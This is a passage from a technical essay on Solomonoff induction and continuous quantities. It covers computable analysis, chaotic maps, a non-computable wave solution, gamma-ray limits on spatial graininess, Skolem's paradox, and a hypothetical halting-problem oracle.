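
The program receives the name of x from outside instead of generating it, so x need not be computable. Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, point out that Turing's original definition covered only computable arguments, since he saw no general method of describing a real number. A few years later he introduced machines that can consult an outside source of information, which would have removed the restriction. With the modern definition, one finite program represents a law at every point of an interval, even though the points are uncountable.

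Every computable function is continuous. As *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (2025) briefly explains, this is because a program can read only a finite part of a name before it prints something. Suppose the program has read q₀ to q_k and then prints a fraction within 2^(−n) of f(x). Each of these terms lies strictly within its permitted distance of x, so the same terms could also begin a name of any x′ close enough to x. Given that name, the program would print the same fraction, which must then be within 2^(−n) of f(x′) as well. So f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most 2 · 2^(−n). Since this holds for every n, f is continuous.

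One function that fails the test is f(x) = 0 for x < 1/2 and f(x) = 1 for x ≥ 1/2. If the name begins 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, the program can't safely print anything close to 0 or to 1, because x could still be slightly below 1/2 or slightly above it. Reading more of the name may not help, because every later term may also be 1/2.

The mathematician Émile Borel had already stated around 1912 that computable functions must be continuous. Avigad and Brattka quote his further remark that, to calculate a function in practice, one also needs to know how much its value varies when the variable does. The modern term for this information is a modulus of continuity. As *Cheap Non-standard Analysis and Computability* (2018) defines it, it is a function m on the whole numbers such that

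if |x − y| ≤ 2^(−m(n)), then |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ 2^(−n).

For the falling stone, m(n) = n + 4 works because 9.8 is less than 2⁴. Every computable function on a closed and bounded interval has a computable modulus, according to *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014). A program can therefore compute in advance how precisely it needs the input.

### From instrument readings to bits

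Solomonoff induction predicts strings of bits, and an instrument's readings can be encoded in bits because its display can show only finitely many values. A thermometer that reads from −50.0 to 52.3 degrees in tenths of a degree has 1,024 possible readings, so each reading takes 10 bits. One reading a minute for a year gives a string of about 5.3 million bits. A hypothesis about the weather has to assign probabilities to such strings, but it does not have to output a temperature to infinitely many decimal places.

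The rounding creates a small difficulty. The display jumps from 20.1 to 20.2 when the temperature crosses 20.15, and computable functions can't jump. If a law puts the temperature at exactly 20.15, a program that waits for its approximations to determine the reading will wait forever and print nothing more, so the hypothesis is only a semimeasure. A slightly longer program that contains the right reading for that moment avoids the problem.

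Noise usually removes the difficulty. Near 20.15 degrees, a real thermometer sometimes shows 20.1 and sometimes 20.2, and the probability of the higher reading rises smoothly with the temperature. If the noise distribution is computable, this probability is a computable function of the temperature. The law, the starting conditions and the noise together then define a computable measure on strings of readings, so the regret bound applies to it.

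The programs in M are not given starting conditions or constants such as the strength of gravity, so they must either contain these values or spread probability over them with a density. When readings are noisy, an unknown constant in a smooth family typically adds about ½ log₂ n bits to the code length of n readings, as the unknown bias of a coin does.

### Fixed grids and programs without a step size

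Some critics object that no program can contain a true real variable, so Solomonoff induction has to replace each continuous law with a grid that divides space and time into steps of a fixed size. The program must specify the step size, and coarse steps tend to need fewer digits. The prior would then favour coarse grids and give zero weight to a law with no grid.

The premise that coarser grids get more weight is roughly right, though the effect can be small. A program can specify a step of 10^(−k) by stating only k, which takes about 2 log₂ k bits in a simple self-delimiting code. That is about 7 bits for 10^(−10) and 13 bits for 10^(−100), so the finer grid gets about a hundredth of the coarser grid's weight. A step size with 35 arbitrary decimal digits would take about 116 bits to specify.

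The conclusion about laws with no grid is wrong. For example, if a substance starts at an amount of 1 and decays at a rate equal to the amount left, exactly 1/e remains after one unit of time, or 0.367879 to six decimal places. A program with a fixed grid divides that time into N steps and removes 1/N of what is left at each step, so it ends with (1 − 1/N)^N.

| Number of steps N | Computed amount | Error |
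|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.348678 | 0.019201 |
| 100 | 0.366032 | 0.001847 |
| 1,000 | 0.367695 | 0.000184 |

Each step adds an error of at most 1/(2N²), later steps don't magnify it, and there are N steps, so the total error is at most 1/(2N). A program can therefore take the requested precision 2^(−s), set N = 2^(s−1) and print the result. Its text contains no particular N, and its answers converge to 1/e as s grows. It expresses the continuous law itself, and like every program it has positive weight. Such programs are also practical. *Exact Real Arithmetic with Perturbation Analysis and Proof of Correctness* (2015) develops a method for real arithmetic on the principle that any finite part of the output needs only a finite part of the input.

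Observations can distinguish the continuous law from a grid only if the instrument is fine enough. A reading to two decimals is 0.37 under the continuous law and 0.35 under a 10-step grid, but it is also 0.37 under a 100-step grid. A third decimal distinguishes the law from the 100-step grid, and a fourth distinguishes it from the 1,000-step grid. If the readings never became finer, a sufficiently fine grid and the continuous law would give every string the same probability, so they would be a single hypothesis for M.

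Suppose the instruments keep improving and the readings keep agreeing with the continuous law. Infinitely many grids will always remain consistent with the readings, because they are too fine for the instruments to detect. But the weights of all the grids have a finite sum, so the combined weight of the remaining grids shrinks towards zero as the coarser ones are ruled out. The program without a step size keeps its initial weight, so its posterior odds against all the grids together grow without limit, contrary to the objection. The odds grow slowly, however. If the step 10^(−k) has a weight proportional to 1/k², the combined weight of all steps finer than 10^(−k) is roughly proportional to 1/k, so improving the resolution from 10^(−10) to 10^(−100) improves the odds only about tenfold.

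Part of the objection is correct. After any finite amount of data, the odds between the continuous law and a very fine grid depend on the prior, and so on the choice of universal machine. A non-computable constant of nature also has no program, so M can represent it only through approximations and densities. Machines that operate directly on real numbers could store such a constant exactly, but they are not programs in Solomonoff's sense. M also contains no separate hypothesis for the claim that a quantity has infinitely many digits that never affect any reading.

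### The doubling map

In the examples so far, a small error in the starting conditions leads to a small error in the prediction. Many physical systems are chaotic, meaning small errors grow rapidly. The doubling map is a simple model of this behaviour. Its state is a number x between 0 and 1, and at each step x becomes 2x, minus 1 if 2x is 1 or more. The observer sees a 1 if x is at least 1/2 and a 0 otherwise.

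*Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (Gisin, 2018) uses this map to show what chaos does to the digits of a number. If the starting point x has the binary expansion 0.b₁b₂b₃…, doubling it moves every digit one place to the left, and subtracting 1 where necessary removes the digit in front of the point. The next state is 0.b₂b₃b₄…. Whether a state is at least 1/2 depends on its first binary digit, so the nth observation is bₙ, the nth digit of the starting point.

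If the start is 1/3, the state alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and the observations are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. This hypothesis is deterministic and loses no bits, so M's total loss is at most the hypothesis's complexity, K. If K is 30 bits, M can give the correct next observation a probability of 1/2 or less at most 30 times, because each such prediction adds at least one bit of loss. The same reasoning applies to a start at √2 − 1, although the program has to compute more digits of √2 as the observations continue.

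A fixed grid fails here. If a program stores x to k binary places, each step shifts the digits left and puts a zero in the last place. After k steps x is exactly 0, and the program predicts only zeros from then on. A program that computes √2 − 1 to as many places as it needs avoids this problem.

For a start drawn uniformly at random, the first n observations equal a given string exactly when the start lies in a particular interval of length 2^(−n). The observations therefore follow the uniform measure, like the flips of a fair coin. If a predictor gives the next 1 the probability p, its expected loss at that step is

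−½ log₂ p − ½ log₂(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals exactly one bit. No predictor that sees only the past observations can do better on average, whether or not it is computable. Since M dominates the uniform measure, it loses at most n bits plus a constant over n steps.

The starting point is thus a real parameter that takes n bits to specify over n observations, whereas the bias of a coin takes only about ½ log₂ n, because the starts that still fit the data form an interval only 2^(−n) wide, compared with about 1/√n for the biases. At every step, M therefore falls one bit further behind a predictor given the exact value of a random start. Measuring the start to 10 binary places, or about one part in a thousand, determines only 10 observations, and each further observation requires twice the precision. Gisin contrasts this with stable systems, such as a single planet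 orbiting the sun, where predicting to precision ε requires measuring the start to about the same precision.

The first n digits of a starting value can have a short description even if the value is non-computable. For example, the binary digits of the number r record which programs halt, and the first n of them can be described in on the order of log₂ n bits. M's loss over n observations is therefore also of that order, although the exact sequence has zero weight.

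The doubling map also shows that computability can depend on how one describes a number. A program can compute the map on binary digits by deleting the first digit, but no program can compute it on names, because the map jumps at x = 1/2. Turing noticed this problem in 1937. Avigad and Brattka explain that no program can turn every name of a real number into its binary digits, since after the approximations 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 the first digit could still be either 0 or 1. Each computable number still has a program that outputs its digits. A uniformly random starting point hits a jump with probability zero, so the probabilities of the observations remain computable.

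### A wave equation with a non-computable solution

The choice of description matters more for a famous result about waves. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that computable initial data for the wave equation can lead to a non-computable solution. The equation describes, for example, the spread of sound in air. In suitable units, it is

∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z² = ∂²u/∂t²,

where u is the height of the wave at each place and time. Avigad and Brattka describe an initial wave u(x, y, z, 0) that is at rest and computable but becomes non-computable after one unit of time. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022) gives a version in which even the height at one computable point, at one computable time, is a non-computable number.

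The mechanism is easiest to see for an initial wave f(ρ) that depends only on the distance ρ from a centre. By the standard solution formula for three dimensions, the height at the centre at time t is

u(centre, t) = f(t) + t · f′(t).

At time 1, the waves from all points at distance 1 reach the centre. The wave's value at the centre then depends on both the height and the slope of the initial wave at those points. A very low ripple can have a steep slope if its crests are close enough together.

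We can use this to make the height at the centre equal to r. For every program i that halts, let sᵢ be the number of steps it takes. Add to the initial wave the ripple

2^(−i) · 2^(−sᵢ) · sin(2^(sᵢ)(ρ − 1)),

and let it fade out smoothly away from ρ = 1. Its height is at most 2^(−i−sᵢ), so programs that run for a long time contribute almost nothing. To compute f to within 2^(−n), it is enough to run the first n programs for n steps each and add the ripples of those that halt. The initial wave is therefore computable. At ρ = 1, however, ripple i has height 0 and slope 2^(−i), however long the program ran. The slopes add up to the sum of 2^(−i) over all programs that halt, which is r. At time 1, the height at the centre is f(1) + f′(1) = 0 + r.

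Pour-El and Richards derive such examples from a general theorem. Under a technical condition, a linear operation turns all computable inputs into computable outputs exactly when it is bounded, meaning it magnifies changes in the input by at most a fixed factor. *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* traces the failure for the wave equation to the slope term, which makes the operation unbounded. In the example above, a ripple of height 2^(−i−sᵢ) changes the result by 2^(−i), so the operation magnifies it by a factor of 2^(sᵢ), which has no upper limit.

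Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 that the result depends on how one represents the waves. Avigad and Brattka report that Weihrauch and Zhong proved the solution is computable if one treats the equation in physically realistic spaces of functions. In the example, the initial wave has a computable name if the name records only heights, but not if it also records slopes, because the slope at ρ = 1 is r. Heights alone are a poor physical description because a wave's energy also depends on its slopes, so a ripple too low to notice can still carry energy to the centre.

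Some authors have taken the original result to suggest that a wave could compute more than any Turing machine. Avigad and Brattka consider this implausible, and the example supports their view. To prepare the wave, an engineer would have to know which programs halt or else build arbitrarily fine ripples, and a stray ripple of height 2^(−i−sᵢ) could change the result as much as a halting program would.

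A law with a non-computable solution has no exact program, but the consequences for prediction are also modest. An instrument at the centre would read r to a finite number of binary places. M's loss on fifty places is at most about 50 bits plus a constant, even if the digits have no pattern.

### Gisin's case against infinitely precise numbers

Pour-El and Richards's example requires an initial wave with infinitely fine detail. Gisin argues that nothing physical has infinite detail. A typical real number contains infinite information, which he illustrates with Borel's example of a single number whose digits encode the answers to all yes-or-no questions in every human language. Storing a bit takes space, so a finite volume can hold only finite information. Gisin concludes that the position of a marble's centre of mass can't be given by three real numbers. He also cites the Bekenstein bound,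 a result from black hole physics that limits the information in any region.

Gisin proposes replacing classical mechanics with a theory that has the same equations but uses finite-information numbers. These include all computable numbers and numbers whose distant digits have no value yet. In the doubling map, the billionth digit of the starting value would be undetermined at first and would take a random value by the time it mattered. Stable systems would behave as before, while chaotic ones would be truly random. According to Gisin, the theory makes exactly the same predictions as classical mechanics, so all the evidence for classical mechanics supports it equally.

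Even if information takes up space, a marble might not store its own position. *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, a 2020 response to this line of argument, distinguishes between a thing and its representation. One could use that distinction to reply that the digits belong to our description of the marble in chosen units, and that the marble doesn't have to contain them. Another weakness, which Gisin concedes, is that a marble is ultimately a quantum object, so classical mechanics isn't the right theory of its exact position.

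The dispute makes no difference to Solomonoff induction's predictions. In one theory of the doubling map, all the digits of the starting value are fixed at random in advance, while in the other they arise by chance one at a time. Both theories give every string of n observations the probability 2^(−n), so they are the same measure, with one weight in M. No sequence of observations could shift weight from one to the other.

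### Gamma rays and the graininess of space

A gamma-ray measurement seems to support the other side. Many physicists think space may be grainy at the Planck length, about 10^(−35) metres. *INTEGRAL challenges physics beyond Einstein* (2011), a European Space Agency press release about its gamma-ray satellite, reported that any graininess must be at a scale of 10^(−48) metres or smaller. Some people have inferred that nature calculates positions to at least 48 decimal places, perhaps with no limit, but the evidence for this is weaker than the number makes it seem.

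In *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation using INTEGRAL/IBIS observations of GRB041219A*, Laurent, Götz and colleagues (2011) tested Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion. Some theories of quantum gravity violate it slightly, so that light's polarization, the direction in which it oscillates, rotates as the light travels. The rotation increases with the square of the light's energy and accumulates over distance. The team compared the polarization of gamma rays from a distant explosion in two energy bands, 200–250 and 250–325 kiloelectronvolts. The angles differed by 21 degrees, with an uncertainty of 47 degrees, which is consistent with no difference.

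In units where Planck's constant and the speed of light are 1, the theory they tested relates a wave's frequency ω to its wave number k by

ω² = k² ± 2ξk³/M_Pl.

Here M_Pl is the Planck scale in a common convention, and ξ measures the strength of the violation. The data gave ξ < 1.1 × 10^(−14). This limits a coefficient, and Laurent and colleagues don't state a grain size in metres. The press release doesn't derive its figure, but we can recover it by converting M_Pl to a length of about 8 × 10^(−35) metres and multiplying by the limit on ξ, which gives 9 × 10^(−49) metres.

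A small coefficient implies small grains only if grains would produce this particular term and the term's size would be proportional to the grains' size. Laurent and colleagues instead think the term is most probably absent, perhaps because a symmetry of nature forbids it, in which case it would be zero whatever the size of the grains. The next possible term is proportional to k⁴/M_Pl², and for it they found only ξ < 2.6 × 10⁸. They describe this limit as too weak to be constraining, since physicists expect ξ to be at most about 1. Taking the square root of the limit and converting as before gives about 10^(−30) metres, much longer than the Planck length.

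The data for this explosion are also in doubt. *Tests of Lorentz Invariance* (Wei and Wu, 2021) notes that other researchers have disputed the reported polarization, and its table of results marks the detection as refuted. But later measurements of other explosions support the limit. The same paper lists limits of about 10^(−16) on a closely related coefficient. The most recent study, *New Tests on Lorentz Invariance Violation Using Energy-Resolved Polarimetry of Gamma-Ray Bursts* (Wei, 2025), examined five explosions and found no sign of a violation, with limits between 10^(−15) and 10^(−16). It assumes that all the gamma rays from each explosion started with the same polarization angle, whatever their energy, and it uses estimated distances for four of the five explosions.

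So the coefficient is tiny, but inferring a grain size from it remains doubtful. Wei and Wu point out that the coefficient vanishes in every theory that keeps CPT symmetry, under which physics stays the same if one swaps matter with antimatter, mirrors space and reverses time. Polarization tests of this kind therefore cannot detect graininess in theories with that symmetry. A more general test checks whether photons of different energies arrive at different times. One analysis of arrival times from a 2009 explosion found that any effect proportional to the photon's energy must have an energy scale of at least 7.6 times the Planck energy. For an effect proportional to the square of the energy, the limit was only 1.3 × 10¹¹ gigaelectronvolts, which corresponds to a length of about 10^(−27) metres. Grains at the Planck length could therefore have an effect of that kind that no one has noticed.

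Even a reliable limit of 10^(−48) metres would have little effect on the weights in M. It would rule out the coarser grids but leave every finer grid and the programs that have no fixed step size. If a grid with a step of 10^(−k) metres has weight proportional to 1/k², moving the limit from 10^(−35) to 10^(−48) metres would reduce the combined weight of the remaining grids by only about 27 per cent.

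## The statement that the real numbers are uncountable

The examples of the coin and the falling stone required programs to compute with members of a continuum. Mathematicians also make statements about the continuum as a whole, such as Cantor's theorem that no list contains every real number. A program that derives this theorem from axioms and draws further conclusions more plausibly contains the idea of an uncountable set than one that only prints the sentence.

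### A program that lists the theorems of set theory

Nearly all ordinary mathematics follows from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). ZFC is a theory in first-order logic, whose sentences combine basic relations with expressions such as "not", "and", "for every x" and "there is an x". Its only basic relation besides equality is membership, written ∈. Numbers, functions and lists are particular kinds of sets, so a sentence about real numbers abbreviates a much longer sentence about sets.

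ZFC has infinitely many axioms, but they follow a few patterns that a program can recognise. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. A program can therefore go through all finite texts in order of length, check each one, and print the last sentence of every text that is a proof. Every theorem of ZFC eventually appears, including Cantor's theorem that the real numbers are uncountable.

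People have also written formal proofs of Cantor's theorem. In the Metamath Proof Explorer, an online library of machine-checked proofs, the page *Real and Complex Numbers* collects the basic laws of arithmetic as theorems of ZFC, and *ruc* (2004) proves in thirteen lemmas and a final step that there are more real numbers than positive integers. The last lemma, *ruclem13* (2004), is that no function maps the positive integers onto the real numbers.

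Such a program can be quite short. Yedidia and Aaronson, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), describe a Turing machine that lists everything ZFC can prove and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZFC cannot prove this. They expected this design to need a huge number of states (rows in the machine's instruction table) and used a different one with 7,910. In *Three announcements*, Aaronson reports that Stefan O'Rear then built a 5,349-state machine that searches directly for contradictions. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind by October 2026 had 215 states. It was built for ZFC without the axiom of choice, which Cantor's theorem does not need.

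A machine with 215 states and two tape symbols has 430 instructions, each of which specifies a symbol, a direction and the next state. Writing them all down takes about

430 × (2 + log₂ 216) ≈ 4,200 bits,

or roughly 500 characters of text. A version that prints theorems would be somewhat longer.

This program can help predict what mathematicians will prove. Suppose the data consist of conjectures, each followed by a 1 if someone proves it within ten years and a 0 otherwise. A hypothesis could search all proofs up to a certain length and give a 1 high probability if it finds a proof of the conjecture. Without a limit on length, the search would run forever on a conjecture that has neither a proof nor a refutation, and the hypothesis would make no further predictions. If the version with a limit takes 5,000 bits, M's total loss is at most 5,000 bits greater than that version's, however many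 conjectures follow. If the proof search saves half a bit per conjecture, the total saving matches the program's length after about 10,000 conjectures. The program will still make errors, because mathematicians can overlook a short proof or find one longer than the limit.

### Countable models of set theory

The program's list includes the sentence "there is an uncountable set". Whether this sentence is about uncountable sets depends on what its symbols refer to. A model of ZFC is a collection of objects with a relation between them that makes every axiom true when ∈ refers to that relation and "every" and "there is" range over the objects in the collection. Leopold Löwenheim in 1915 and Thoralf Skolem in 1922 proved that if a countable set of first-order sentences has an infinite model, it also has a countable one.

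To prove this, we start with any infinite model N and select countably many of its objects. For every formula and every choice of selected objects to which it refers, we add one object from N that satisfies the formula, if there is one. Formulas are finite texts that refer to finitely many objects, so there are only countably many cases, and the selection remains countable. The new objects create new cases, so we repeat the step forever. The collection of all selected objects, 𝓜, is countable. If an object in N satisfies a formula about members of 𝓜, then some member of 𝓜 does too, so exactly the same sentences are true in both models.

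If ZFC has a model, it therefore has a countable model in which "there is an uncountable set" is true. This is Skolem's paradox. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox* explains, it is not a contradiction, because a set x is uncountable if

there is no f such that f pairs the natural numbers with the members of x,

and in 𝓜 the words "there is no f" cover only the objects in 𝓜. In the same way, "Anna has no sister" is true of the people in a room if her sister is at home.

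The details are simplest if ∈ in 𝓜 is real membership and every member of a set in 𝓜 is also in 𝓜. The set R that serves as the real numbers in 𝓜 then contains only the real numbers that are in 𝓜. There are countably many of these, so some list contains them all, but that list is not in 𝓜. Cantor's diagonal argument still produces, from any list in 𝓜, a real number in 𝓜 that the list omits. If the argument is applied to the list of all members of R, the number it produces is outside 𝓜. Similarly, the axiom that every set has a set of all its subsets guarantees in 𝓜 only a set of those subsets that are in 𝓜.

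No program can compute a countable model of ZFC by numbering its sets and deciding, for any two numbers, whether one set is a member of the other. *Computable quotient presentations of models of arithmetic and set theory* (Godziszewski and Hamkins, 2017) proves this, even when several numbers may stand for the same set. The result depends on taking membership as the basic relation. *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem* (2022) constructs a theory that has a computable model and is equivalent to ZFC without choice, in the sense that the terms of each can be defined in the other. But no program can decide membership in that model either, since this would contradict the earlier result. The theorem-listing program doesn't need a model, because it only applies rules to sentences.

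### Whether axioms can fix the meaning of "uncountable"

Some papers draw strong conclusions from the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. *Axiomatizing mathematical conceptualism in third order arithmetic* (2009) argues that nothing we can formally say would distinguish an uncountable universe from a countable one, so we seem to have no prior conception of an uncountable universe. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, a paper on priors that favour short programs, cites the theorem to suggest that a continuum beyond finite strings of symbols may exist only in the imagination.

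The theorem alone does not support this second conclusion. Another version shows that any axioms with an infinite model also have an uncountable one, so the axioms fit both readings. Michael Resnik and Paul Benacerraf therefore asked why we should conclude that all sets are really countable when we could equally conclude that they are all uncountable. Joel Hamkins's view that set theory describes many universes, none of them privileged, suggests an answer. Every set in one of these universes becomes countable in some larger universe, and once countable, it stays countable in all larger ones. But this answer requires accepting Hamkins's view on other grounds.

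Ernst Zermelo replied in 1930 by stating the axioms in second-order logic, which can also refer to any collection of objects in a model, whether or not a formula defines it. Under one second-order axiom, any collection of members of a set is itself a set. The countable model 𝓜 violates this axiom. The outside list of R is a collection of pairs, each consisting of a natural number and a member of R. All these pairs belong to a single set in 𝓜, so the axiom would put the list in 𝓜. R would then be countable in 𝓜, contrary to Cantor's theorem. More generally, Zermelo proved that every model of the second-order axioms correctly classifies sets as countable or uncountable.

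The next disagreement is about the phrase "any collection, however arbitrary". According to Ignacio Jané, Skolem argued that such a phrase cannot introduce uncountable sets, because one must already understand them to use it. Hilary Putnam argued that the second-order axiom is "just more theory", meaning another sentence that needs an interpretation. His critics answer that they are describing how to interpret the axioms, not adding a sentence to them. Putnam replied that this begs the question, because the dispute is about whether such descriptions have a definite meaning.

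It makes little difference for programs who is right, because a program can use second-order logic only by applying rules to texts. Leon Henkin showed in 1950 that the standard rules remain valid if "any collection" covers only some collections, and that the axioms again have countable models under this reading. A program that applies these rules therefore prints the same theorems under both readings. Human mathematicians use the same symbols and rules, so if they do refer to uncountable sets, something else must explain how.

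In *Representations of uncomputable and uncountable sets* (2008), the mathematician Andrej Bauer argues that it is meaningless to discuss representing a set without specifying the operations one wants to perform on it. He imagines two banks that agree to send each other the word "hi" in place of every credit card number, which fails when one of them needs to know a digit. By this standard, the axioms of ZFC adequately represent the real numbers for deriving theorems, but they do not enable a program to compute an arbitrary real number.

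### A supposed list of the computable reals

A reasoner confined to programs can compute only countably many real numbers, because there are only countably many programs, but no program can list exactly the computable real numbers. Suppose some program prints a list of programs, the nth of which computes a number rₙ between 0 and 1, and that every computable number in that range is some rₙ. We can then use the list to compute a number d in the same range that is not on it.

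The construction starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At step n, the nth program computes a fraction within w/10 of rₙ, where w is the width of the current interval. If this fraction is at or above the interval's midpoint, the next interval is the left third of the current one. Otherwise, it is the right third. In the first case, rₙ is at least 0.4w above the left end of the current interval, so it lies outside the left third. In the second, rₙ is less than 0.6w above the left end, so it lies outside the right third.

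For example, the list could begin with 1/3, √3/2 and 3/4.

| Entry | Fraction received | Midpoint | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2/3 to 1 |
| √3/2 | 0.87 | 0.833 | 2/3 to 7/9 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.722 | 2/3 to 19/27 |

The intervals shrink to a single point, d. After s steps we know d to within 3^(−s), so d is computable. But d differs from every rₙ, so the list is incomplete.

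It is easy to list all programs, but many of them never return an answer at some level of precision. If such a program were the nth entry, the construction would wait forever at step n. No program can remove exactly these entries, because the result would be the list that we have just shown to be impossible. Bauer calls the set of infinite binary sequences that programs can print "computably uncountable", because from any computable list of them we can compute a sequence that the list omits.

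Bauer uses this fact against the argument that computers cannot represent uncountable sets because there are only countably many computable sequences. He objects that the argument mixes computable sequences with a non-computable list of them. His objection shows that a version of Cantor's theorem holds even when everything must be computable. But it does not increase the number of hypotheses with positive weight in Solomonoff's prior, because the proof that these are countable does not require a program that lists them.

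This resembles Skolem's paradox, because a list of the computable reals exists but is not computable, just as the list of R exists outside 𝓜. However, the theorem that every bounded increasing sequence has a limit is true in 𝓜, where all the axioms of ZFC hold, and false if "sequence" and "limit" refer only to computable objects. For example, the number r, whose binary digits record which programs halt, is the limit of a computable increasing sequence of fractions but is not computable.

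Uncountability also depends on which rules of logic a program uses. The construction of d uses the fraction that each program returns, but a list of real numbers alone does not provide these fractions. Classical logic avoids the problem because a number either lies in the left third or does not. Intuitionistic logic does not assume that every statement is either true or false, so the proof needs a further axiom to choose all the fractions. *The Countable Reals* (2024) constructs a mathematical universe with intuitionistic logic in which the real numbers are countable if we define each one by the fractions below it and the fractions above it. They are still uncountable there if we define them by converging sequences of fractions.

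### Whether programs make claims about what exists

Some critics argue that a program cannot express a scientific theory, because its instructions move and combine symbols without specifying what the symbols stand for. If a program calculates a planet's position to sixteen digits, a reader cannot tell from its text whether the position has only sixteen digits or is a continuous quantity that the program approximates.

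M takes each program's output as an exact prediction of the observations. A physicist might use a program that stores the doubling map's starting value to 50 binary places as an approximation, and stop relying on it after 50 observations. As a hypothesis in M, the same program predicts only zeros from then on, and it loses all its weight when a 1 appears. A program that computes more digits as needed is a separate hypothesis with its own weight. Reading a program as exact and reading it as an approximation therefore correspond to different hypotheses in M whenever the two readings imply different observations. When they imply the same observations, the critics are right that nothing in M distinguishes them.

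Another objection is that a person can suppose that the world is non-computable, while no program corresponds to this supposition. This is true, but the supposition alone gives no probabilities for observations, because every finite string can begin a non-computable sequence. Some more specific versions do have programs, such as the uniform measure, which gives probability 1 to the set of non-computable sequences because there are only countably many computable ones. But if a theory implies non-computable probabilities for the observations, no program expresses it exactly.

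Defenders of Solomonoff induction often reply that its hypotheses are meant to predict, not to describe what exists. This fits the definition of a hypothesis and is enough for the regret bound. But saying that only finite observations matter would be too strict. Bauer at first took this position, arguing that asking whether non-computable sequences exist in nature is meaningless because we only ever observe finite beginnings. A reader, Sridhar, replied that the same argument would apply to the claim that some sequence contains only finitely many zeros, which physicists accept. Bauer conceded that he had been hasty and that the predictions of the laws of physics are what matter. M can also support claims about an infinite future, such as that all later ravens are black.

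The reply is a problem for anyone who wants Solomonoff induction to be a complete theory of knowledge, because M has no separate weights for theories that predict the same observations but disagree about what exists, such as Gisin's physics and classical mechanics in the case of the doubling map. Taking the shortest program that makes the right predictions as the true description of the world is a doubtful way to settle such questions. Which program is shortest can depend on the universal machine, and a difference of one bit would be a weak reason to prefer one account of reality to another.

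Other defenders point out that a program can contain an abstract theory and reason from it. For example, one could contain ZFC and a law of physics stated in terms of real numbers, and search for proofs of sentences such as "the reading at noon is 20.1". This answers the objection that programs cannot use ideas such as uncountability. But if another program calculates the same readings directly from a formula, the two programs define the same measure, and no reading can be evidence for one over the other. The direct program also does not need the roughly 4,200 bits for the logic and the axioms, so it would usually contribute far more to the measure's weight. Including the theory can be useful if the data also contain the work of mathematicians, because the same axioms then help to predict which theorems they will prove.

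## A box that claims to solve the halting problem

A program can reason about uncountable sets by applying rules to finite texts, but there are tasks that no program can perform. A well-known thought experiment uses one of them as an objection to Solomonoff induction. Aliens offer to sell us a sealed black box. They claim that if we type in a program, the box will display, a millisecond later, "halts" if the program would eventually stop and "never halts" if it would run forever. Every answer we can check is correct. Most people would come to think that the claim might be true, and some would become confident of it, but M gives it zero weight however many answers turn out to be correct.

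### The halting problem and Chaitin's constant

The halting problem is to determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. This is easy for some programs, but for others it requires solving a hard mathematical problem. For example, a short program can check the even numbers from 4 upward and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which has been an open question since 1742. A halting oracle, a device that answers correctly for every program, would settle the conjecture with one query.

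Turing's proof that no program can be a halting oracle works by contradiction. Suppose a program H could correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of H's prediction. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "never halts", D stops, so H is wrong about D either way.

Gregory Chaitin defined a single number that contains the answers to all halting questions. Take a universal machine with self-delimiting programs and feed it random bits from a fair coin. Chaitin's constant, Ω, is the probability that the machine eventually stops:

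Ω = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that halt.

If a toy machine had just the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111, and only 0 and 110 halted, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, or 0.101 in binary.

We can use the first n binary digits of Ω to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. We run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a program p halts, until the total reaches the number formed by those n digits. If another program of at most n bits halted after that, it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω. So any program of at most n bits that is still running will never halt. The time this takes grows faster than any computable function of n, so the digits are far less convenient than the box.

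The first n digits of Ω have no description much shorter than n bits. We can use them to find which programs of up to n bits halt, collect everything those programs print, and pick a string that none of them prints. That string therefore has complexity greater than n bits. But a program could produce it from any description of the digits plus a fixed number c of additional bits, so the description must have more than n − c bits.

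### Zero weight and good predictions

To apply M to the box, we need to record its answers in bits. Suppose we ask about every program in a numbered list, in order, and write 1 for "halts" and 0 for "never halts". If the box is always right, the record is the infinite sequence h, the binary digits of the number r from the earlier sections. The hypothesis that the box is always right gives probability 1 to every beginning of h and 0 to every other string. A program that approximated these probabilities would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The hypothesis therefore has no program and zero weight, and its weight stays zero when we update by Bayes' rule.

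The other hypotheses in M cannot make up for this by jointly giving h a positive probability. Suppose that M's probability for the beginnings of h fell towards a limit of 0.10 as they grew longer. From some length on, it would be below 0.12. Two different continuations of that beginning, of equal length, could not both have a probability above 0.09, because their sum would exceed 0.12. The true continuation would have at least 0.10, so it would be the only one above 0.09. A program could find it by approximating M from below and so compute h, which is impossible. The same reasoning excludes every positive limit, so M gives probability zero to the prediction that the box will never make a mistake.

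M still predicts the individual answers very well, for the same reason it does well on a coin with bias r. A program that contains the number of halting programs among the first 2^20 (about a million) can run them until that many have stopped, then print all the correct answers. This number takes about 20 bits to state, the exponent 20 takes about 9, and the rest of the program has some fixed length c. By dominance, M's total loss on the million correct answers is at most about 29 + c bits, so it can give the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less at most about 29 + c times.

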